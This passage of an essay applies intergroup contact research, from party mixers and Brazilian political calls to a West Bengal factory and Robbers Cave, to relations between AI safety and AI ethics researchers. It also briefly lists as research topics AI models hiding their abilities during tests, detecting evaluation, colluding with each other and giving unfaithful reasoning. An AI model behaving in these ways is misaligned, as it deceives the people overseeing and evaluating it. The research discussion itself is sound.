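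The 402 participants each had a poster that described a medical problem and what they needed to solve it. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned them to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. Half the people in each room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from every room. The main difference between pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms was therefore the chance to talk face to face.

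Among pairs in the same room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs in different rooms. This 75% increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in some models and at the 10% level in others. The twelve rooms averaged 33 or 34 people, which makes about 6,500 same-room pairs, so the sessions produced roughly eight extra partnerships. That is a decent result for one evening, but most participants gained no new partner.

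The two studies differ on who benefits, which matters for safety and ethics researchers because they read different literatures. At Jussieu, the rise was larger among laboratories with little overlap in their keywords or references. Catalini argues that such laboratories would otherwise not have known about each other's work. At Harvard, the effect was stronger for pairs in the same clinical area. An earlier version of the Harvard study, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also reported a greater effect for people who had already written papers together.

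Neither pattern is well established. Catalini's estimates for unlike laboratories are significant only at the 10% level. In the keyword comparison, unlike laboratories gained 1.8 percentage points and similar ones gained 0.6, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The disagreement might also come from how much time researchers had. The Harvard applicants had only a few weeks to find a partner and write a proposal, which favours partners whose work they already understand. Laboratories at Jussieu had years to discover how a stranger's methods could help them. If so, a one-day workshop would mostly help researchers who already work across safety and ethics, and people from opposite ends of the two fields would need much longer.

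### People at parties talk to their friends

The Harvard organisers assigned people to rooms and gave them something to discuss, but conference receptions usually do neither. Ingram and Morris (2007), in *Do people mix at mixers?*, invited business executives on a part-time degree course to an 80-minute party with food and drinks and told them to talk to whomever they wanted. Each guest wore an electronic tag that detected other tags facing it within eight feet. Ingram and Morris counted an encounter when two tags stayed in repeated contact for at least a minute.

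The average guest was on friendly terms with about a third of the others before the party and had about 14 encounters during it. Only 5% said their main aim was to strengthen existing relationships, and the other options on the list were all about forming new ones. Even so, the 92 executives in the analysis were much more likely to talk to people they already liked, and they stayed longer in those conversations.

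The executives did not, on average, prefer people of their own sex, race, educational background or type of job. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can fail to mix with another group at a party without wanting to avoid it. An ethics researcher could spend a reception among other ethics researchers simply because nearly all their friends work in ethics. But the executives were classmates, and there was no particular conflict between their professions. Researchers who have read insults about their field may be more selective about whom they talk to.

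Ingram and Morris found one exception to the lack of preference. Guests were more likely to join a group, and to stay in it, if it already included someone of their own race. If professional fields work similarly, a safety researcher would find it easier to join a group of ethics researchers that already included another safety researcher. Organisers could seat two people from each field at every table, though nobody seems to have tested this with researchers.

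A party can be useful even to people who meet nobody new. The guests told Ingram and Morris that they valued the chance to strengthen existing relationships, according to Columbia Business School, and Morris thinks such events are good at turning acquaintances into friends. A conference might therefore improve relations between the two fields more in its third year than in its first, if the same people return and some of them have met people from the other field in the meantime.

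### Seeing the other group without meeting it

Being near people from another group without talking to them can make attitudes worse. In a 2014 experiment, Ryan Enos had Spanish-speaking people wait for trains alongside regular commuters in mostly white suburbs of Boston. They did little more than stand on the platform, but after some days the commuters became more hostile to immigration than a control group. Enos calls this "intergroup contact" in his paper's title, although most commuters only saw or overheard the newcomers.

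Unlike strangers on a train platform, colleagues who share a floor know why the others are there and can start a conversation without seeming odd. Still, they can notice a lot about another team without speaking to it. Members of a small ethics team who see the safety team next door hire five people in a year may become more resentful, and watching from across the room wouldn't correct a mistaken idea of what the new hires do. Enos's result is a reason to take this risk seriously, but an employer can't use it to estimate how likely the risk is.

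### The people who avoid contact

People also differ in how much they want to meet the other group. Researchers can only learn how contact affects reluctant people by persuading some of them to take part. Blattner and Rasocha (2025) did this in *Breaking the Bubble* by paying supporters of the Brazilian left and right to talk to each other.

They recruited participants through social media advertisements that did not mention politics. More than 5,000 people completed a first survey, in which they chose between money and various conversations. Because the choices could affect real payments, participants had a reason to answer honestly. On average they wanted 45 reais, about $8.40, to spend half an hour discussing politics with someone from the other side, twice as much as for the same conversation with someone from their own. In addition, 63% predicted a hostile confrontation with someone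 from the other side, compared with 9% for a conversation with their own side. The more hostile people were towards the other side, the more they avoided such conversations (a correlation of 0.44).

Blattner and Rasocha then offered nearly everyone 104 reais, roughly twice the daily minimum wage. People who had asked for that much or less could be randomly assigned to join an unmoderated video call with a political opponent, watch a short video about such conversations, or watch a film about cooking or travel as a control. Of those assigned to the call, 89% stayed for the full half hour and more than 40% talked for over an hour.

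The calls reduced hostility by about 0.4 SD immediately afterwards, on a measure comparing warmth towards one's own side with warmth towards the other. Part of the change came from participants feeling slightly cooler towards their own side. Participants also chose which of two households should receive a real cash payment. The share who favoured a well-off household from their own side over a poor one from the other side fell from 11% to 4%. The effect on warmth shrank considerably over the following weeks, but a significant reduction in hostility remained after three months.

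Contact helped reluctant participants most. The reduction was more than twice as large among people with above-median hostility as among the rest, and more than 50% larger among those with above-median avoidance. Hostile participants rated their conversations slightly worse than other participants did, but they had expected such unpleasant conversations that an ordinary one was a pleasant surprise. People paired with a hostile opponent improved somewhat more than people paired with a mild one, and having an avoidant partner made little difference.

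Blattner and Rasocha describe a segregation trap, in which hostile people expect contact to go badly, so they avoid it and never discover their mistake. The experiment supports this account for most of the reluctant participants, but not for the most reluctant. About a fifth of participants wanted more than 104 reais, and none of them received a call. The video reduced their hostility less than it reduced other people's, so a conversation may not have helped them most.

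The effect might also be larger among hostile people for a simpler reason. Someone who already feels almost as warmly towards the other side as towards her own has little hostility to lose, so hers would fall less than a hostile participant's even if she learned just as much from her calls.

### Who would join a mixed team

A manager who staffs a mixed team with volunteers will probably attract the researchers who already dislike the other field least. Suppose a laboratory employs 40 safety and ethics researchers, of whom 10 dislike the other field. Contact improves the attitudes of those 10 by 0.2 SD and everyone else's by 0.1 SD, a ratio close to the one in Brazil. If the manager picks the team at random, its members' attitudes improve by an average of 0.125 SD. If only the other 30 volunteer, the average is 0.1 SD. The two averages are close, but with volunteers, the 10 researchers who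 cause most of the trouble don't join the team, so their attitudes don't improve.

Selection begins before anyone chooses a team, because some ethics researchers object to the companies that build the largest models and would not apply to work for one. So a company can hire ethics researchers and still employ nobody who agrees with the strongest criticisms of safety research.

The Brazilian results don't justify assigning reluctant researchers to mixed teams.

 

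A half-hour call with a stranger doesn't affect anyone's career, but a researcher who resents an assignment can hold up a project for months. Political opponents in Brazil were also too pessimistic about how their conversations would go, while researchers who have been insulted online by members of the other field may have better grounds for pessimism. A cheaper first step would be to offer short paired conversations during working hours and count them towards workload. In simulations based on their data, Blattner and Rasocha found that modest payments reduced hostility more than relying on volunteers did, whatever the budget.

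### How much contact each arrangement creates

A shared venue creates little contact between the fields unless the organisers structure the event. At an ordinary reception, most people would probably talk to friends from their own field. A workshop in the Harvard format with 20 safety researchers and 20 ethics researchers would have 400 possible cross-field pairs. If each pair's chance of a joint application rose by 0.12 percentage points, as it did at Harvard, the organisers could expect about one extra joint application for every two workshops. The true figure may well be lower, since the Harvard effect was weaker for pairs from different clinical areas and the participants there had a grant to compete for. Conversations, which also count as contact, would be far more common than joint applications.

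The amount of contact is hardest to predict between adjacent teams. Catalini's figures describe pairs of laboratories, so a safety team beside an ethics team counts as one pair and would have about a 2% chance of a joint paper in a given year. The chance is probably higher for two teams that study the same AI models, because many pairs at Jussieu had no subject in common. Casual conversation should be much more frequent than joint papers, especially if the teams share a kitchen or a weekly seminar. But the teams can also ignore each other for years, and their employer would have no particular reason to notice.

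A mixed team creates by far the most contact, because its members have to talk to finish their work. In the experiments Lowe collected, the median contact time was one hour, and half of the experiments introduced participants to only one member of the other group. A team of three safety researchers and three ethics researchers that meets for two hours a week would exceed both figures in its first week. But the researchers could avoid most of this contact by dividing a report into safety chapters and ethics chapters and meeting only to agree on the introduction.

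## Equal status

Members of a mixed team have plenty of contact, but some may have far more say than others. Allport's first condition, equal status, rules this out in the situation where the groups meet, though they can still be unequal elsewhere.

The idea came from studies of desegregated housing and workplaces in the United States, according to *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. Pettigrew and Tropp describe one of the housing studies, which compared public projects in Newark that put Black and white residents in separate buildings with two projects in New York that allocated apartments without regard to race. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours than white women in Newark did, and were more supportive of interracial housing. Black and white residents of the New York buildings were tenants of the same landlord, although the Black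 residents still faced discrimination in jobs and schools.

By this definition, a safety researcher from a well-funded field and an ethics researcher from a poorly funded one can have equal status, as long as the funding doesn't give the safety researcher more authority over their joint project.

### An experiment that varied status

Clochard's correlations can't show whether equal status helps. Greene, Rossiter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico* by assigning status at random. They formed 1,227 pairs of Mexican adults with opposing party sympathies. Some pairs spent about ten minutes in an online chat, answering trivia questions together and discussing whether Mexicans value friendship or professional success more highly. People in a control group did the same tasks alone.

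In the equal version, both partners' answers counted towards the rewards. In the unequal version, one partner was the leader and only the leader's answers counted. The other partner, the follower, could influence the result only by persuading the leader.

Both versions made people behave more tolerantly towards the other side immediately afterwards. Three weeks later, only the benefits of equal contact remained. Lowe suggests that the conditions of contact may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for how large it is at first. If so, an employer who surveyed a mixed team right after its first workshop might find equally warm feelings whether or not the members had met as equals.

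The contrast at three weeks could still be partly chance. Suppose equal contact had an effect of 0.12 SD by then and unequal contact an effect of 0.06 SD, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the two effects would not differ significantly from each other. The important comparison is therefore between equal and unequal contact, rather than between each of them and the control group.

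The inequality in this experiment was also very mild. It lasted ten minutes, and followers had no reason to think that their leaders deserved the role. Supporters of rival parties lack the built-in inequalities of power that *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* associates with race. Inequality in a research team can last for years, and the people who benefit from it often believe they have earned it. This inequality could do more damage than the Mexican experiment suggests, but no experiment has measured this.

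### What gives a researcher status

Leaders in Mexico had a single privilege. A mixed team can be unequal in several ways at once:

- Pay: two people on the same project may be in different pay bands because one is called a research scientist and the other a policy analyst.
- Seniority: if the project lead and her manager both come from safety research, the ethics researchers have nobody above them who has done their kind of work.
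- Access to models and compute: a safety researcher may be able to test an unreleased model whenever he likes, while an ethics colleague has to ask him to run each test for her.
- Authorship: in machine learning, the first author usually gets most of the credit. An ethics researcher who spends six months interviewing users and is then listed fifth has little to show a future employer.
- Whose evidence counts: a benchmark may suggest that a chatbot is safe while interviews with 30 users suggest that it harms some of them. If the benchmark decides whether the company releases the chatbot, and the interviews go into an appendix, the interviewers are in the follower's position.

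An employer can equalise pay and access by changing a policy, but it is harder to change whose evidence counts, because people may not notice that they favour one group's kind of evidence. *Racialized ethnic boundary-making in multilingual Kazakhstan* proposes the hypothesis that a mixed workplace can preserve a hierarchy when everyone treats one group's language or accent as normal. An AI company could treat quantitative tests as normal in the same way. Researchers might then include a benchmark score in a safety report without having to justify it, while a colleague who interviewed 30 people would first have to explain what anyone can learn from them.

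### How outside status gets into a team

Even if a team gives all its members the same grade and the same access, they may not listen to each other equally. The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain why. It covers groups whose members share a task and need one another's ideas to do it well, so it should apply to a mixed team. The process has five steps:

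1. Members notice a difference that carries prestige outside the group, such as race, gender or occupation.
2. Unless something shows that the difference is irrelevant to the task, they treat it as a clue to who will be good at the task.
3. They expect better work from the higher-status members. The lower-status members often share this expectation.
4. The higher-status members get more chances to speak and more approval for what they say. When people disagree, the others usually give way to them.
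5. The group's decisions then reflect the higher-status members' ideas, which seems to confirm that they were the most able.

Suppose a team has to test whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. One member is well known for his research on the internal circuits of language models. That work has nothing to do with loneliness, but the others ask him first, and he proposes an automated test. An ethics researcher who has studied lonely users speaks near the end and suggests interviewing some of them. The team adopts his plan and remembers him as the one with the good ideas, even though nobody has been rude to the ethics researcher or dislikes her field.

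Deferring to experts on their own subject is sensible, but according to contact theory it becomes a problem when it extends to other subjects. This is a particular risk for safety and ethics researchers because their joint projects will usually include questions that only one of the two groups has studied.

An experiment in Chile suggests that people's status outside a task can change the effect of contact even when the task treats everyone alike. In *Sing Along with the Common People*, Mackenna randomly assigned university students to groups from similar or different social backgrounds. The students spent about 20 minutes on a joint task and then played games that measured cooperation and generosity. Lowe classifies this contact as meeting all four of Allport's conditions, but its effect depended on the students' own background and their partners'. Mixing made students from lower-status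 households more generous and cooperative towards their own group. Mackenna measured this on the same day, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

### Cohen's classroom interventions

Elizabeth Cohen, a sociologist at Stanford, tried to interrupt this process in schools. In the early 1970s she studied groups of two Black and two white boys who played a board game that required joint decisions. The white boys tended to dominate, though nothing about the game favoured them. With Susan Roper, she then taught Black boys to build a radio and had them teach white boys how. Raising the Black boys' expectations of themselves was not enough to end the white boys' dominance, but the groups came much closer to equality when the white boys' expectations had changed as well.

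Cohen later developed two methods that teachers could use during ordinary lessons. In the first, the teacher explains that a task needs many different abilities, and that nobody in the group has all of them but everyone has some. In the second, the teacher watches for a low-status pupil doing something useful, then tells the group exactly what the pupil did and why it helps. In 1995, Cohen and Rachel Lotan reported that, across 13 primary-school classrooms, low-status pupils took part more where teachers used these methods more often, and high-status pupils took part no less. Teachers were not randomly assigned to use the methods more or less often, so those who used them most may simply have been better at managing group work.

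A mixed team could copy the radio lesson. If a project requires user interviews, the ethics researchers could train their safety colleagues to conduct them, and everyone could then do a few. The safety researchers would learn how hard it is to ask a question without suggesting the answer. Praising an ethics researcher's "valuable perspective" without naming anything she is good at would achieve much less.

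This proposal depends on two uncertain steps. Cohen worked with children, who have no publication records to compare, and established researchers may be slower to change their opinions of each other. She also measured who spoke and who had influence, not how much the pupils liked each other. The Mexican experiment gives some reason to expect that more equal participation would make improved attitudes last, but nobody has tested the two steps together.

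### Which field has the higher standing

The most direct evidence on the status of safety and ethics researchers comes from interviews that Bo and colleagues published in August 2026. One interviewee, who has more than ten years' experience and researches governance at a North American university, said that "the safety groups have money and presence". The remark was about the community around the IASEAI conference, so it doesn't describe relations inside any workplace.

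Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 people, of whom 14 worked at universities, two at non-profits and one in industry. The sample therefore includes almost no one from the companies that build the most powerful models and can decide who gets access to them. The interviewees had also volunteered to discuss research with human participants, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that most were probably already sympathetic to it.

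The interviews contain several examples of unequal prestige. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted improvements on benchmarks, was slipping social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research. A researcher who did theoretical work avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. The method's low prestige and a prejudice about gender reinforced each other, much as Berger's theory would predict.

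Such pressures seem less common among the 93 survey respondents. They rated how much various obstacles had affected their ability to do human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. Low prestige may harm a few people badly while most barely notice it.

Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how useful they found evidence from human methods, such as testing a safeguard with users, and non-human methods, such as an automated benchmark, for four risks. For a severe risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher than non-human methods. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and in both groups it was 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Technical researchers therefore preferred human methods by about 0.4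 points for severe current risks, but rated the two kinds almost equally for severe future risks such as human extinction.

Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue human methods, but the ratings show only that they value these methods less than sociotechnical researchers do. The sociotechnical researchers could be overvaluing them. The survey's categories also don't match the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, so the difference is only a rough guide to what happens when researchers from the two fields disagree about evidence.

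Money can affect status even when both groups receive the same amount. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. If a manager gave each half of a mixed team the same budget and then compared the number of papers, researchers who run human studies would look unproductive.

Ethics researchers probably have higher standing in some places. At FAccT and AIES they make up most of the audience, and a safety researcher who presents work on loss of control there may have to spend half her talk justifying the subject. University departments that judge candidates by peer-reviewed publications also favour ethics researchers over people who have published mainly on safety forums. Some safety researchers, however, discount academic credentials. A technical interviewee in Bo and colleagues'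 study suspected that the safety community is prejudiced towards thinking that much of the good research comes from outside traditional academia. The two fields partly disagree about what should confer status, so a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could each enter a joint meeting believing that they outrank the other.

The subject of a project can also affect its members' status. A team would naturally consult the members who know about discrimination if a regulator asked whether a hiring tool discriminates against disabled applicants, and the safety researchers if the question were whether a model can hide its abilities during a test. Alternating between such projects would give each field a turn as the expert, though these are guesses, and nobody has measured the effects on status.

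### Contact and the weaker group's demands

Contact may also benefit the two groups unequally. *Building Bridges in the Context of Inequality* (Duong, Mehl and Jany) describes a survey of almost 5,000 white and Māori New Zealanders. Wherever they lived, white people with more Māori friends had better attitudes towards Māori. Among Māori in mostly white neighbourhoods, having more white friends made no apparent difference, perhaps because they met white people all the time anyway. An ethics researcher at a company full of safety researchers may be in a similar position.

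But the stronger group can also be the one that reacts badly. Lowe describes youth camps that he and his colleagues ran for Hindu and Muslim boys in India. Boys with more teammates of the other religion became 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger of that religion, mainly because of how the Hindus, the dominant group, reacted. In Mousa and colleagues' experiment, the Lebanese adolescents, also the dominant group, accounted for the lower attendance at the cultural event. The evidence is too mixed to predict whether safety or ethics researchers would benefit more from a joint team.

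Some critics worry that successful contact can make a disadvantaged group less likely to challenge inequality. Ethics researchers who come to like their safety colleagues might stop asking for a larger share of the budget, and a survey of attitudes would show only that feelings had improved. Duong and colleagues report that some researchers call this the sedative effect. They cite a 2007 study in South Africa, in which Black people with more interracial contact had better racial attitudes but recognised less discrimination and were less supportive of policies against it. Duong and colleagues call the study an experiment, but it was a survey, so people who saw less discrimination may already have been more willing to mix.

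An experiment supports part of the worry. *Bridging or Breaking* (2024) notes that contact that stresses what two groups have in common can lead the weaker group to see the stronger as fairer than it is. Tamar Saguy and colleagues demonstrated this in 2009 by giving one group of students the power to divide extra course credits between two groups. Before the credits were divided, the groups discussed either what they had in common or their differences. The weaker groups expected a fairer division after discussing what they had in common, but the stronger groups favoured themselves just as much as they did after discussing differences.

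*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2023) combined 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07) and were slightly less inclined to take collective action (−0.06) or support policies that would repair past wrongs (−0.07). A correlation of −0.07 is about 0.14 SD by the conversion formula used earlier, and it accounts for only half of one per cent of the variation between people.

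Reimer and Sengupta are cautious about these results. The associations varied a lot between studies, and 25% to 36% of the studies, depending on the outcome, found the opposite pattern. They also suggest that people with many friendly contacts may have fewer hostile ones, and hostile encounters go with stronger support for change. When they controlled for negative contact, positive contact was no longer associated with any of the three outcomes. Friendly colleagues might then have no sedative effect, and an ethics researcher might make fewer demands because she had experienced less hostility.

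For a mixed team, the size of the risk probably depends on what the ethics researchers are demanding. If they stop complaining about their own pay, the harm falls mostly on them. But many also argue on behalf of people outside the company, such as job applicants whom a model rejects unfairly. If friendship made the researchers less willing to press a colleague about that, the applicants would lose an advocate without knowing it. This is only a possibility, since none of the studies that Reimer and Sengupta combined concerned researchers. A manager could watch for it by recording how often researchers from each field object to a plan and what happens to their objections, as well as asking how people get along.

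### Where the condition is met

Of the possible arrangements, a mixed team is best able to meet the equal status condition, because one employer controls most of what gives its members status. It would come close if both groups had the same job grades and the same access to the model, agreed on authorship before starting, and could each delay publication until the other had answered a serious objection. Even if all members have the same salary and job title, the team plainly fails the condition if the ethics researchers join only at the end to review a finished study, or if only the safety researchers can run the model.

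Adjacent safety and ethics teams are less likely than mixed teams to have equal status. Each team can respect its own members while having little influence on the other, and the larger one will usually have more to offer managers. If the safety team can stop a release and the ethics team can only write a memo about it, they don't have equal status, however friendly they are. Giving both teams the same power over releases would help, though it would not create any contact between them.

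Everyone at a shared venue may have the same badge and the same 20 minutes to speak, but differences in status from outside the venue are hard to exclude. Safety researchers seem to have the advantage at IASEAI, judging by one interviewee's remark, and ethics researchers probably have it at FAccT. Organisers can share out keynote talks and programme committee seats, but they can't do much when one participant hopes another will fund her next project.

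No published study appears to have compared the pay, authorship or influence of safety and ethics researchers on the same team. A manager could start by reviewing a team's last ten disagreements and noting which field's evidence changed the plan. If it was nearly always the same field's, that field may have had better evidence, or the team may have stopped listening to the other one. An outsider who read the evidence without knowing who produced it would have a fair chance of telling which explanation was right.

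## Common goals and cooperation

Two researchers with equal status can still work against each other. Allport's next two conditions address this by requiring that both groups want the same outcome and that they have to work together to get it. The two conditions often occur together, but a team can meet one without the other.

Common goals and cooperation can occur separately. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher both want their company to withdraw a chatbot that has told users to stop taking their medication. They have a common goal, but they are competing if each tests the chatbot alone in the hope of publishing first. Two of their colleagues cooperate without a common goal when they build a tool for searching the chatbot's logs. One wants to write about models that mislead people and the other wants evidence for a regulator, so they have no further reason to talk once the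 tool works.

### Robbers Cave

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran the best-known study of rivalry and cooperation between groups in 1954, at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys aged about 11 into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, which spent the first week apart. The researchers then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes. The boys traded insults, burned flags and raided each other's cabins.

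Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and some of the meals ended in food fights. Sherif then staged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. When the water supply failed, all the boys searched for the blockage. They pooled their money to hire a film. When a truck meant to fetch food would not start, both groups pulled it with a rope. After several days of this, the hostility had largely gone, and many boys had friends in the other group.

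The Robbers Cave study is a weak basis for predictions. Sherif had no comparison camp without the joint problems, so nobody knows how much of the hostility would have faded anyway after the tournament. The researchers posed as camp staff, staged the crises and also judged the boys' behaviour. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes an earlier camp that Sherif abandoned in 1953 when the boys would not turn on each other. The study also can't separate the effects of common goals from those of cooperation, because repairing the water supply was both a shared goal and a joint task.

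### Teammates and opponents

Lowe used his cricket league in India to compare contact between teammates with contact between opponents. He randomly assigned players to single-caste or mixed-caste teams. He also randomly chose each team's opponents, so some players met members of other castes mainly by playing against them.

Having teammates from other castes clearly improved how players behaved towards those castes. When players chose a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes picked roughly 50% more players from other castes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that playing on the same side helps, despite Clochard's negative correlation for common goals. Facing opponents from other castes seemed to make relations worse, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

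Lowe then varied teammates' incentive to compete with each other by paying some teams for their joint performance and others for each player's own performance. Mixed teams improved relations about equally under both schemes, so some rivalry between teammates who shared a goal did not undo the benefit.

This is encouraging for research teams, whose members nearly always compete for credit. A manager probably doesn't need to abolish individual bonuses before putting safety and ethics researchers together. But only one person can be the first author of a paper, while several cricketers in one team can have a good season. The runs that earn a cricketer money also help the team to win, whereas a researcher can sometimes gain credit by holding back a dataset until her own paper is out, which delays everyone else.

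People who share a goal can still leave the work to others. Robbett and Matthews (2021), in *Polarization and Group Cooperation*, had Democrats and Republicans play an online public goods game just before the 2020 US election. In this game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows and is split equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money. Groups with members from both parties cooperated less than groups from a single party. However, they did no worse than groups whose members did not know one another's politics, so people may have trusted their own side more rather than the other side less. When players could punish those who held back, the groups no longer differed. Although a research team can't fine its members, it can write down what each person has agreed to do, for whom and by when.

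### The factory in West Bengal

The closest experiment to a mixed team of AI safety and AI ethics researchers took place in an Indian factory that makes packaged bakery products. In *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, Ghosh (2025) randomly assigned 586 Hindu and Muslim workers, all men, to mixed or Hindu-only teams for four months. Their tasks varied widely in interdependence, the degree to which one member needs another's contribution to finish the work.

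In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Ghosh explains how he measured this. Assistants with stopwatches visited every section of the production lines and recorded how many minutes in ten the workers had to coordinate directly to keep production going. Most sections were near zero or near ten.

| | High-dependency tasks | Low-dependency tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Workers on a fast conveyor belt each pick up every second or third piece | In a mixing room, one worker weighs ingredients, another arranges the flour and a third mixes |
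| Direct coordination | Nine or ten minutes in ten | Two minutes in ten on average |
| Breaks | Teammates have to cover for each other | Workers mostly choose their own times |
| Effect of mixing on output | A loss that disappeared within four months | Little or none |
| Effect of mixing on Hindus' attitudes | Improvement | Little or none |

No production line was entirely Hindu, so Ghosh compared lines that had mixed teams only in the high-dependency tasks with lines that had them only in the low-dependency tasks. Lines with mixed teams in the high-dependency tasks produced about 5% less over the whole experiment, but the gap shrank from more than 20% at the start to less than 1% by the end of the fourth month. Yet Hindu workers' attitudes towards Muslims improved in the high-dependency tasks, where mixing had lowered output.

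Ghosh attributes both results to the Hindus' expectations. About half of them had worked in all-Hindu teams, whereas every Muslim already had Hindu teammates. He argues that many Hindus underestimated how hard Muslims worked. Working fast on a conveyor belt achieves little beside someone slow, so these Hindus held back and output fell. The Muslims worked hard anyway, and the Hindus gradually noticed that output was better than they had expected. In the mixing room, a worker could do his job without forming an opinion of his neighbour's effort.

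Other results fit this account. Muslims were more likely than Hindus to give up break time for teammates, particularly Hindu teammates, although Hindus were at first more likely to blame Muslims for low output. Teams whose Hindu members had worked with Muslims before lost little or nothing. But much of the improvement came from the Muslim minority giving up their breaks. In a mixed research team, the smaller group might similarly spend evenings explaining its methods to everyone else, which would fall short of equal status.

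The evidence for task interdependence is weaker than the evidence for mixing, because Ghosh assigned the teams at random but mostly left workers in their existing tasks, which the firm had given them as vacancies came up. High-dependency work was also more monotonous and gave people less freedom to move around, and either could have affected how teammates got on. Supervisors' daily ratings of each section show the same pattern as the output figures, but less clearly. Mixing lowered the average rating, on a scale up to 5, by 0.036 points in high-dependency tasks and 0.014 in low-dependency ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The final survey took place by phone in April and May 2020, during the pandemic, so Ghosh had to rely on workers' own reports of their attitudes.

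Religious tension rose in West Bengal after India passed a citizenship law in 2019 that many people thought discriminated against Muslims. During that period, mixing reduced performance even in the low-dependency tasks. A public dispute like the one in 2023 might disrupt a mixed research team whose members had been getting on well, even if they worked on separate parts of the project.

### A quiz that needs both partners

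Interdependence can take less than four months. Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025) paired Republicans with Democrats for about an hour in *Defusing political animosity in the United States with a cooperative online quiz game*. The game, Tango, makes partners useful to each other because some questions favour Democrats, such as one about the characters in the television series *Stranger Things*, and others favour Republicans, such as one about the family in *Duck Dynasty* (Harvard Gazette, *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal*, 2025). Partners agree on their answers by chat, so each regularly sees the other know something useful.

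The game also includes facts that are awkward for one side. Democrats are more likely to know that immigrants in the United States commit relatively few crimes, and Republicans are more likely to know that assault-style weapons account for relatively few gun deaths. Players still enjoyed the game. Across five experiments with 4,493 participants, four of them pre-registered, Woodley and colleagues found that playing with someone from the other party made people warmer towards that party and fairer when they divided money. Players also came to think the other party had a better opinion of them. These changes lasted up to four months, though an improvement in attitudes to democracy lasted only a week.

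Woodley and colleagues built the quiz game Tango on the idea that mutually beneficial cooperation reduces animosity, but their players also spent an hour chatting with a stranger from the other party. Earlier experiments found that online conversation between supporters of opposing parties reduces animosity even without a quiz, so the questions may account for only part of the effect. Researchers could isolate the questions' effect by comparing Tango with a version in which both partners know the same things.

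A team could easily adapt the game for its first meeting. Pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher might look for flaws in a real evaluation. Only the safety researcher would be likely to spot some flaws, such as the model being able to tell it was being tested, and only the ethics researcher would be likely to spot others, such as the test users all being students. An hour of this would at least show each partner what the other is good at, though not whether they want the same thing from the project.

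### Problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground by labelling the risks and remedies in their collection of papers from both fields. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- People can't understand how a system reached its output.
- Designers specify what a system should do incorrectly or incompletely.
- Benchmarks are misleading, or other researchers can't reproduce the results.
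- Governance is too weak, for example because countries don't coordinate their rules.
- Developers don't disclose what data they used.
- A system meets situations unlike those in its training data.
- People use AI systems maliciously.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers often have different goals when they work on the same problem. Ethics researchers may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant contest a decision, while safety researchers usually want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. A diagram of the model's circuits would not help the applicant, and safety researchers would learn very little from a one-sentence reason for the rejection. The two groups also differ on governance, where ethics researchers emphasise liability and accountability and safety researchers emphasise technical reliability.

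Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study the collection of people's data without consent, AI systems that manage workers, and the unequal effects of AI on the environment. Safety researchers study outsiders' tampering with a system's reward signals, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Any of these would be a poor first choice for a common goal, since half the team would be helping with somebody else's project.

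This map is approximate. One of the two researchers labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently. Two papers with the same label can also have little in common.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to sort the themes of the 163 papers that take up the other field's positions or combine its concerns with their own. The most common theme, found in about three quarters of the papers from each field, was what an evaluation can prove. Ethics researchers complained that benchmarks often don't define what they measure. Safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might be responding to something else, such as the word "not". Because both groups found that a test can measure the wrong thing, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that a joint account of what evaluations can prove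 is probably the largest opportunity for collaboration.

Their second suggestion is to study how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other. Methods for reducing abusive language, for example, can make a model's predictions biased against marginalised groups. Such problems suit a mixed team, since a researcher who knows only one of the safeguards can't see the conflict. They are also largely unexplored. None of the 59 papers that engaged closely with both fields dealt with making models robust to attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

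### Competition for money and attention

Even researchers who share a problem may compete for the means to study it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the whole divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. The best-known complaint about attention, the distraction argument, is roughly that the public and politicians can worry about only so many things at once, and human extinction takes up more of their concern than an unfair hiring program because it is more dramatic. According to this argument, regulators and funders respond to that concern, so people whom AI systems are already harming get less help.

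Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the second step in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms.

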